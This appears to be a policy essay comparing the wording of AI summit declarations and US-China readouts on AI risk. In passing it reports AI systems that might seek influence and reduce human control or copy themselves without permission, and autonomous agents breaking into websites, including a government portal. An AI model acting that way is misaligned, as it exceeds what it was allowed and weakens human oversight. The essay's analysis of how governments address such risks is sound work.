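The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" covers both a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot and an AI system that nobody can control, so governments that disagree about which is more likely don't have to settle the question.

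The harm is described as "stemming from the most significant capabilities", which limits the claim to the strongest abilities. "Significant" is a neutral word, since it could also describe a valuable ability. "These AI models" means frontier models. Most of the governments at Bletchley had no company that built such models, so they were agreeing to a sentence about products made in other countries.

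In the next sentence, governments responded by affirming that "deepening our understanding" of these risks, and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In the paragraph before, they had affirmed the urgency of "addressing" everyday problems such as bias and privacy. So they agreed that it was urgent to act on familiar harms and to study catastrophic ones. That position is defensible when the evidence is thin, but it is weaker than the word "catastrophic" might lead people to expect.

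The extracts that Milligan and Deutsch published make it possible to see what changed after 16 October.

| Draft of 16 October 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
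| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "AI must be designed" to be safe | "AI should be designed" to be safe |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

"Dangerous" occurs four times in the extracts from the draft and never in the declaration. For example, "potentially dangerous" became "potentially harmful". Most of the edits soften the claims. The change from "significant" to "serious" is a possible exception, since "serious" is arguably stronger, but the drafters may have wanted to avoid using "significant" twice in one sentence.

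The largest loss is the clause about AI systems seeking influence, which described how people might lose control if a system gathered power for itself. The adopted phrase only names a category of problem. In Beijing five months later, the scientists included a red line against AI systems unduly increasing their own power and influence, so the idea was acceptable to at least some senior Chinese researchers. The Seoul ministers' text does not include it.

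Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked for these changes. There is no evidence that China did, and a government with large AI companies would also have had reasons to dislike "dangerous". The European Commission seems unlikely to have asked for the cut about influence, because Milligan and Deutsch reported that the EU wanted attention to advanced systems losing control. The comparison does show that Britain kept "catastrophic" through the negotiation and gave up much of the explanation around it.

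The compromise also allowed different readings in the press. Fortune (2023) quoted the line about catastrophe but focused more on the passage about human rights, fairness and privacy, which it read as a response to people worried about AI's immediate effects "as opposed to more arcane fears" about a rogue system.

### The disputes behind the text

At the hearing a week later, Greg Clark asked which points had been hardest to agree. Clifford declined to describe the negotiations and instead named three themes on which "big unanswered questions remain". These were not necessarily the most disputed points in the negotiations.

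He began with open-source models, which their makers release in full for anyone to run and modify. Supporters told the summit's organisers that openness lets outsiders see how powerful systems work and stops a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents answered that a company can't take back a model once it has released it, so publishing a dangerous one is "irreversible proliferation". Clifford said the issue came up in the communiqué as well as the roundtables, yet the declaration doesn't use the term "open source". The argument appears only in one item of the UK Government's Chair's Summary, which records a debate with safety on one side and innovation and transparency on the other.

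Later hosts were more willing to include open AI in their statements. The Paris statement includes a focus on "open AI models", subject to each country's own rules, and in New Delhi governments praised "open-source AI applications" but added "where appropriate". Neither text mentions proliferation.

Clifford then discussed how broadly to define "safety". He rejected the usual split between long-term and short-term risks, arguing that 12 months is a long time in AI. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside him, said the press had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about extinction. One demonstration at the summit showed a chatbot giving less ambitious advice when it received cues that the user was working class. Clifford thought it was "semantics" whether to call that a safety problem, but the question matters to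 drafters because the answer determines what a promise on "AI safety" covers. The governments avoided the question by giving everyday harms their own paragraph and calling all of those issues "critically important".

Another issue was the gap between countries that make AI and countries that only use it. Clifford expected the next models to cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to train. The few companies that could afford this were all in the United States, London or China, with some hopefuls in Europe. He asked whether such concentration was right if the models were as powerful as their makers claimed. The declaration doesn't answer that question, but it includes a paragraph on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It also uses the word "inclusive" six times and "catastrophic" once. The drafters presumably included some of this to get Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia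 to endorse a text about frontier models.

### The New Delhi draft

For New Delhi, an EU document allows a closer comparison of the draft with the adopted text. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a copy of the draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February 2026. NewsX (2026), an Indian broadcaster, printed the full adopted text after the summit. It differs from the draft only in removing a blank for the number of countries, adding a comma, and changing "complimentarily" to "complimentarity", which is still a misspelling. The official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens with the same words, apart from the British spelling of "centred".

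Member states received a third version for approval on 13 February, between the dates of the other two. This version, in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), has the same wording as the 10 February text. All three versions contain the grammatical error "we will work to fostering".

So negotiators had settled the substance before the summit opened. The ministers' speeches in New Delhi had no effect on the wording, and the extra day India took at the end could add signatories but did not change the text. The American position is also easier to understand given this timing, because when Kratsios rejected "global governance" from the stage, his government already had a finished text that contained nothing it needed to oppose.

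The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. The most interesting bargaining probably happened between mid-January and that date, but no earlier version seems to be public. Without one, nobody can say who removed what, if anything. India may have proposed a sentence on catastrophic risk that the United States or another government struck out, or it may never have written one.

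The limited evidence favours the second account. Brookings describes the summit as a turn away from "AI safety" as the organising idea and towards adoption and development, and a host with those priorities did not need anyone else to edit its draft. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the wide endorsement, especially by the United States, pointed to an agenda that was "AI-industry approved" (Khaleej Times, 2026). She may be right that the text suits the industry, but lobbying, American pressure or India's own plans could each have produced the same wording.

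### Scoring four risk passages

The simple score below makes it easier to compare texts of different lengths. It covers only the passage in each text that deals most directly with risk: the paragraph on frontier AI and the related promises at Bletchley, the paragraphs on severe risk in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the paragraph on "Trust and Safety" in Paris, and the section on "Secure and Trusted AI" in New Delhi. Each passage gets 0, 1 or 2 on each of three points.

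- Harm: 2 for a word that means harm on a catastrophic scale, 1 for a lesser or unspecified harm or risk, 0 for none.
- Cause: 2 for a description specific enough that someone testing a model could look for it, 1 for a general category such as misuse, 0 for none.
- Action: 2 for a promised product with a deadline, 1 for a promise to co-operate or carry on with no deadline, 0 if governments only recognise or note things.

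| Text | Harm | Cause | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bletchley gets full marks for "catastrophic" but only 1 for cause, because "misuse" and "issues of control" are categories. It could arguably have scored 2 if it had included the October draft's clause about systems seeking influence. The Seoul ministers' statement scores lower for using "severe" instead of "catastrophic", but higher on cause because it describes what a dangerous model might do, such as helping a non-state group make a chemical weapon or copying itself without permission. The ministers also aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

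In Paris, governments mentioned only risks to "information integrity" and said they would "keep addressing" them. In New Delhi, they recognised the importance of security and the development of a voluntary platform for sharing tools. The rule gives no credit for such recognition.

Some of these scores are debatable. Ministers at Seoul had only "the ambition" of meeting their deadline, so a stricter reader would give Seoul 1 for action, leaving it level with Bletchley. The two also tie, at 6, if harm counts double. But no choice of positive weights lifts Paris above either of them, because it scores no higher on any point and lower on at least two. New Delhi comes last for the same reason. Anyone relying on such a score should have a second person apply it without seeing the first result.

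### How a failed negotiation appears on the page

A low score can mean that negotiators argued over a subject and dropped it, or that they never raised it. Some traces in the texts help distinguish the two.

A joint statement can ignore a promise made in the previous one. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers wanted proposals on thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement of February 2025 doesn't mention thresholds. It commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Work on thresholds stopped between the two meetings, perhaps because governments disagreed or because France had other priorities.

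A subject can also be moved to a document that fewer governments have to defend, as happened with open-source models at Bletchley. The host can even publish a text that no government has to defend. Britain did this with its summaries of the roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), noting that it was publishing them as chair and that they were not British policy.

A statement may also repeat a sentence from an earlier one in weaker terms. At Bletchley the governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It looks as though someone started from the Bletchley sentence and softened it until every government could accept it, but this is a guess that the missing January drafts could confirm or refute.

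Clumsy grammar is a less reliable sign of late compromise than people tend to assume. The British draft of 16 October already contained, in almost the same words, the Bletchley Declaration's odd sentence "These issues are in part because those capabilities are not fully understood".

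## Agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China mostly do without a joint text on AI, and so without the drafts, square brackets and silence procedures used to negotiate one. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva, and their presidents discussed it in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Each time, the two governments gave separate accounts. Readers have to compare these accounts to find out what was agreed, which takes longer than reading a declaration but shows what each government chose to add or leave out.

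### Geneva and Lima

The talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 were the first the two governments had held specifically on AI. Biden and Xi had called for them six months earlier at their summit in Woodside. The American account is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's account appeared in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The two accounts give almost the same list of attendees, with six Chinese bodies and three American ones.

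The two accounts match on little else. The Americans described a discussion of "AI risk and safety". The Chinese added global governance and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for it. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and the Chinese recorded their objection to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. Neither account mentions the other side's complaint. Only the Chinese account reports a shared view, the uncontroversial one that AI brings opportunities and risks.

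Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with this result (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). That may be partly right, but neither delegation in Geneva included defence ministry officials, so other officials probably did much of the work.

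The Lima understanding is still the clearest agreement in the series, because both governments published the same narrow commitment. It also required little change from either of them. The United States had already written human control into its nuclear policy in 2022, and it is hard to imagine a leader who wants to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The harder cases come earlier in the process. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president personally orders a retaliatory strike, a human has still made the decision, so nobody has broken the understanding.

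Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants to build on the Lima agreement, according to AI Safety in China. He suggests that the two countries bring in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

Neither happened, and the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the Geneva meeting stalled. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

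### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He presumably meant hackers and terrorists. The American company Anthropic had recently withheld its model Mythos from the public for fear that hackers would exploit it.

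China's foreign ministry confirmed part of this on 19 May. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Both governments therefore said they had agreed to talk, but only the American side described what the talks would cover.

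Bessent also said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable that China did not confirm. They began about 18 weeks later.

### Washington: one dialogue with two names

The White House published its fact sheet on the September summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quoted the AI passages from both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Apart from the name, the two passages differ only slightly.

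| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a channel "for SI incidents" | Agreed to set up a channel "for AI incidents" |

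The "next exchange" follows an earlier one. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed to establish the dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and that they had already held the first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Some news reports, such as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, wrongly described the November session as the first.

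The commerce ministry also gave a third version of the deadline, "before the end of November". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives the meeting date as 27 November, which would satisfy both Chinese versions. It would satisfy "by November" only if "by" is read loosely. A difference of a few weeks is unlikely to cause a dispute, but the same ambiguity could matter a great deal in a more serious promise.

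The disagreement over the name matters because it affects what a channel for "SI incidents" would cover. "Superintelligence" usually means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly everything, a sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book of that title. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Under the usual meaning, there would be no incidents to report until such a system existed, but Trump's meaning could include incidents involving any chatbot.

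The same article can use both meanings. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* follows the administration in using "SI" for ordinary AI. It also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans, and a member of Congress who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". A reader who applied the administration's meaning to her proposal would think she wants to ban all AI.

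The White House claimed that Xi had accepted the term, but Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. China's foreign ministry then said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", which implies that they had not yet reached one. The ministry avoided contradicting Trump but did not confirm his claim.

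Other wording did pass from one side to the other. In May a Chinese think tank called for "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. In September, according to The Korea Times, the White House described the shared goal as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and named respect, fairness and reciprocity as its principles. Chinese readouts listed the same three principles, so the two accounts do record an agreement on this point. There is no evidence that Washington accepted China's phrase expecting China to accept "super intelligence" in return.

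### What separate documents allow

Because the governments issued two documents instead of one, officials did not have to choose a single name for the dialogue and deny one president his preferred word. Each government could also list the other results of the summit in its own order for its own public, and explain the dialogue in its own way. According to Yeni Şafak, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. American officials would have been very unlikely to sign that statement, but they did not need to object to it.

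The disadvantage shows up later, when the two governments disagree about what they promised. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system built in one country disrupts a port in the other, and neither government uses the channel. The injured government can complain that the other broke its word, but it can only quote the other's own document, which doesn't define an incident or commit that government to reporting one. A joint text could be just as vague, but its drafters would at least have had to discuss those points together.

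With separate documents, the most serious risks also appear only in speeches and interviews. Bessent has spoken of uncontrollable AI agents, biological weapons, and cyber capabilities spreading to non-state actors, but neither government mentioned these in the AI passages it published in September. By the scoring used earlier for the summit texts, those passages would get 1 for harm, 0 for cause, and 1 for action (2 if a dated meeting counts as a product), about the same as the Paris statement.

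### The incident channel

Both governments promised the channel in nearly identical words, so this is an agreement, but what they agreed to build is much less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give.

There is no public sign that the channel works yet. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the news agency AFP wrote that Trump and Xi would try in Shenzhen to bring the idea "closer to fruition" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Stephen Wu, an investor AFP interviewed, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen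 model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick call through an established channel might prevent retaliation. For that to work, the company has to promptly tell the government making the call what happened. The receiving government also has to believe the caller, even though a government that had launched an attack would have good reason to call it an accident.

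Military channels between the two countries are more developed, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Their navies and air forces have written rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and officers review each year how well both sides follow them. They did so in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These talks don't guarantee that either side will answer the phone in a crisis, but the officers know what counts as an unsafe encounter.

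### Chinese proposals for shared terms

Several Chinese experts have suggested how to fill this gap. On 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on relations with the United States. According to AI Safety in China, the essay warned that a loss of control over AI could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social fields. It argued that only China and the United States had the means to lead other countries towards effective governance.

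The CICIR essay's choice of evidence may be its most useful feature for a drafter. The essay relies on the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific report that Bengio chairs, and gives Mythos as an example of the problem. A prominent Chinese institute therefore already describes the risks using a document that neither government wrote, and American officials could borrow terms from that report without appearing to adopt Chinese ones. The essay's five fields are a possible outline for a shared list of risks, but they aren't definitions.

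Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University addressed vocabulary more directly, including "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" in her list of narrow topics for the two governments, along with exercises in which both sides work through the same imagined crisis. In October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November dialogue could focus on standards for classifying and grading risks (Lianhe Zaobao's *王毅：中美有能力发展和管控人工智能* (2026)). None of these is an official Chinese proposal, although a state broadcaster's account is presumably closer to official thinking than a professor's article.

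Grading incidents by severity would let the two governments agree on which ones to report through the channel. In a hypothetical scale, level 1 covers criminals using a model for ordinary fraud. Level 2 covers an AI agent entering another country's government network without anyone having ordered it to, and level 3 covers such an agent damaging power supplies or hospitals. The two governments could then promise to notify each other within 24 hours of anything at level 2 or above. They could do this without agreeing on whether to call the technology "AI" or "SI", or on how likely catastrophe is, but they would have to agree on what belongs in level 2. That would be difficult, since both countries have intelligence agencies that enter foreign networks on purpose.

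### Tariffs and chips

China's commerce ministry counted the AI consensus among the results of the September trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng lead on both tariffs and AI. At the summit, the two governments also announced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and they extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

This arrangement gives the AI dialogue powerful sponsors and a regular schedule, but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. The rule targets firms that rent computing power in other countries because they can't buy the chips. According to Bloomberg, in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote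 the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was preparing at the time to talk to China about AI safety.

China threatened countermeasures, and it has some available. It restricts exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later in November (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Yet chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in the Chinese readout, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

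No published account shows either government trading chip access for a promise on AI safety, and some experts hope the two issues stay separate. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to exclude export controls and cover only a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation. Sun told AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

But the controls are the most consequential U.S. policy on Chinese AI, and China has objected to such restrictions since Geneva. If the talks leave them out, Chinese officials may suspect that "safety" covers only the subjects that suit Washington. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

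This problem will probably become acute over model testing. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Britain had deliberately excluded China from discussion of that subject at Bletchley. Testing methods are less sensitive than the models, but a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal what the tester's own models can do. Trump had told reporters in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks. If Chan is right, a narrower lead could make the dialogue harder at a time when it is more necessary.

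### Shenzhen: three accounts of one conversation

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about AI in war, and he put it in three ways, as The Straits Times reported:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

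These promises differ in what they forbid. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a person would be too slow. A rule about "any military decisions" would seem to forbid that mode. A rule about launching major operations would allow it, and would also allow an AI system to choose every target once a general had ordered the operation to begin.

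"Involved" is also vague, because it covers even an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

In the Chinese account, which Global Times reported from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's account because it also covers civilian AI, but it is weaker because it does not record that Trump agreed or mention the military.

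Trump gave a different account, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI and that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, but he doesn't seem to have said whether he did.

Neither government published an agreed text. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks, including the Chinese readout, mentioned the agreement Bessent described, so Beijing had not confirmed his account in writing. The White House had not yet issued a readout when CNA published its analysis after the summit. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, and China has little obvious reason to reject a principle so close to what it accepted in Lima. But only one side has described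 the principle, on television and in three versions, so it would be hard to show that the other side had broken it.

Some reporters combined the accounts. For example, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) stated the military agreement as fact and then added Xinhua's sentence about human control, which makes the Chinese remark look like confirmation of the agreement.

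The presidents could still settle the matter in writing. According to the Chinese readout, they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

### A checklist for comparing readouts

These questions help decide whether two accounts describe the same agreement. They work best when applied to one claim at a time, because governments can agree at a summit to hold a dialogue but disagree about what to call it.

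1. Has each government put the claim in its own official account? An interview or a social media post is evidence of what one side believes or wants.
2. Who is the subject of the sentence? "The two sides agreed" is a claim about both governments. "Xi called for" is a claim about Xi.
3. Do both accounts promise the same action on the same thing? Where possible, compare the original languages as well as the official translations.
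4. Can you think of an event that would break one version and not the other? If so, the two governments have agreed only on the part that overlaps.
5. How did the other government respond when reporters asked? "Respects" and "attaches importance to" are polite ways of not saying yes, and silence is weaker still.
6. Has anything happened since that required both governments to act, such as a meeting or the naming of officials?

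| Claim | Official account from both? | Same content? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | One agreement, on a narrow point |
| Beijing: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry and Bessent, in an interview | Yes on the dialogue, no on its subject | An agreement to talk, which the September session bears out |
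| Washington: a channel for incidents | Yes | Yes, apart from the name | One agreement, with the working details missing |
| Washington: the leaders will say "super intelligence" | No, only the White House | No | An American claim that China politely declined to confirm |
| Shenzhen: humans stay involved in military decisions | No, only Bessent, in an interview | Partly, on human control in general | Possibly a spoken understanding; not yet an agreement that either side could cite |

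## What a statement tells audiences at home

A government that publishes its own account of a meeting with a rival is writing mostly for people at home, such as voters, legislators, company executives or other officials. Their reaction affects what the leader can agree to next time and whether anyone carries out the last agreement.

### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and has to win acceptance at home at the other. Putnam calls this acceptance "ratification". The term covers a vote in parliament and any other domestic decision a government needs to endorse or carry out an agreement, whether a ministry, a trade union or the general public makes it. Ratification doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military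 had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

A joint statement depends on cooperation at home even though no parliament votes on it. If two presidents promise to warn each other about AI incidents, for example, a company can keep a president from fulfilling that promise by not telling the government what happened. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the leader meant to keep the promise but couldn't. Other governments may find it hard to distinguish from deliberate cheating, since a leader who cheats has reason to blame his parliament or his companies.

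A leader's win-set is the range of agreements that people at home would accept, and two leaders can agree only where their win-sets overlap. On the earlier 1-to-10 scale for the strength of a text, suppose the American president could get anything from 1 to 4 accepted at home, and the Chinese president anything from 3 to 6. They can then publish a text at 3 or 4. If Congress blames China for a cyber-attack and the American upper limit drops to 2, no text is possible, although neither president has changed his mind. But a small win-set can also help a negotiator. If the American limit drops only to 3, the American side can truthfully say that it could never get a 4 accepted at home, and China has to accept a 3 or have no agreement.

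In Putnam's model, both sides have to accept the same agreement. With parallel readouts, each government needs acceptance at home only for its own version. Putnam thought people would tolerate some difference between what a leader says at the international and domestic tables, "but in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." The American and Chinese accounts of 2026 can rarely be tested that way, because they require so little that anyone could observe.

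Putnam's main example, the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, suggests that a non-binding text can change policy. West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift government controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Officials close to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, already wanted the stimulus but expected to lose to the finance ministry and the banks. Schmidt posed as reluctant and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

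The governments kept nearly all of their promises in the end. Carter announced in April 1979 that oil price controls would end, but he phased them out so that prices reached world levels only in October 1981, well after the promised date and after the presidential election. Putnam thinks the governments would very probably not have made these changes on the same scale or at the same time without the summit, though he admits that it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise.

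Similarly, an international promise on AI might help a minister who already wants compulsory testing of models but lacks the support to win the argument in cabinet. But if nobody in the government wants the policy, Putnam's account gives little reason to think that a statement will create the demand. The Bonn promises also included figures and dates, which most AI statements lack.

### Four messages

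A statement on catastrophic AI risk can send at least four messages to people at home:

- The risk is real. Most voters can't judge for themselves whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If governments that quarrel about nearly everything accept that it could, the claim sounds less like one party's obsession.
- The rival will restrain itself too. This answers the objection that strict rules at home would hand the lead to a competitor. It requires some sign that the rival has promised something.
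- The leader is competent. A photograph with foreign leaders can do this as well as any paragraph of the text.
- Nothing more need be done. Voters may conclude that governments now have the problem in hand.

The first and last messages conflict. A drafter who hopes a statement will lead to legislation needs voters to stay worried after they hear about it, while a minister who wants credit for the summit has reason to reassure them.

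Prime Minister Sunak leaned towards reassurance at Bletchley, judging by *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), a commentary for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Before the summit, Sunak had said the overarching risk was that people would lose trust in AI and so miss out on its benefits. Gill wrote that driverless cars and possible cures for cancer dominated the evening news, and that Sunak would have seen this as a clear win. Although the declaration used the word "catastrophic", many people at home heard about the summit through much more cheerful coverage.

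### Whether publicity binds a leader

Some supporters of joint statements argue that leaders find it hard to retreat from a position they have taken in public. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment.

The idea comes from the study of military crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers at home, and this "audience cost" grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A bluffing leader would therefore want to back down early, so one who keeps escalating gives the other side some evidence that he isn't bluffing. By the same logic, a president who publicly promised to stop dangerous training runs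 would give his rival evidence that he intended to do so, because he would suffer at home if he didn't follow through.

The first direct evidence came from survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a story. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told Americans about a country that had sent its army into a neighbouring one. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so any difference in the president's approval had to come from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who had made the threat, and the gap grew if he had escalated further before giving up.

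Tomz showed, at least in experiments, that leaders lose support by backing down. He didn't compare this with the other political losses a leader faces, as Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. A president who loses support by backing down might lose even more by going to war. Trager and Vavreck ran two large experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The same comparison matters for promises on AI safety. Voters may dislike a broken promise, but a leader will weigh their displeasure against the anger of companies, investors and defence officials if he keeps it.

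Snyder and Borghard (2011) made a more basic objection in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would tie their hands, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few audience costs they did find came from people who had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

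The two findings can both be right. An experiment can show that people dislike inconsistency when a researcher points it out and holds everything else constant, but in a real dispute people hear competing accounts of what the leader promised and already have opinions about what he should do. There is also less evidence on agreements than on threats. Bearce and Cook (2015) note that scholars have extended the audience-cost argument well beyond military crises, but that tests of whether individual citizens react as the theory predicts have had mixed results.

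Snyder and Borghard's most useful point for a drafter is that the public can't hold a leader to a warning of unspecified consequences. They also list the excuses leaders use when they don't carry out a threat, and most have an obvious equivalent in AI policy. A leader can say that the event wasn't the kind his threat covered ("this model isn't frontier AI"), that he has already taken some easy step in response ("we have a voluntary arrangement with the companies"), or that he will act later ("when national circumstances allow").

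The support a leader should expect to lose by breaking a promise is roughly the support he would lose if voters saw the breach, multiplied by the chance that his opponents can persuade them there was one. Suppose a breach that voters saw would lose him 16 points, as in Tomz's study. If a statement promises that a government will test every frontier model before release from 1 January, opponents might have a 90% chance of persuading voters that he broke it, for an expected loss of about 14 points. If the statement says that governments will "as appropriate act", as the Bletchley Declaration does, the chance might be 10% and the expected loss less than 2 points. Both percentages are invented, and 16 points is probably too high for AI, since Tomz asked about an invasion. But the expected loss from breaking a vague promise would still be small if the true figure were half or twice as large.

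The closest thing to a real test is the Seoul ministers' aim on risk thresholds, which the Paris statement didn't mention. There is no obvious sign that any of the 27 governments suffered politically at home, and few voters knew about the aim. Gill had expected voters to take little notice of even the Bletchley summit, though famous people attended.

Public commitments can still be useful, but this suggests that general voters are the wrong audience to rely on. Carter's promise at Bonn mattered in an argument among officials. Putnam reports that virtually nobody in the administration, on either side of the oil price debate, dismissed the promise as irrelevant, even after Germany and Japan had irreversibly done their part. Similarly, the people most likely to hold a government to an AI statement are the officials who have to write the next policy paper, or legislators like those who questioned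 Clifford a week after Bletchley, and they will pay attention to its verbs.

### Who delivers the message

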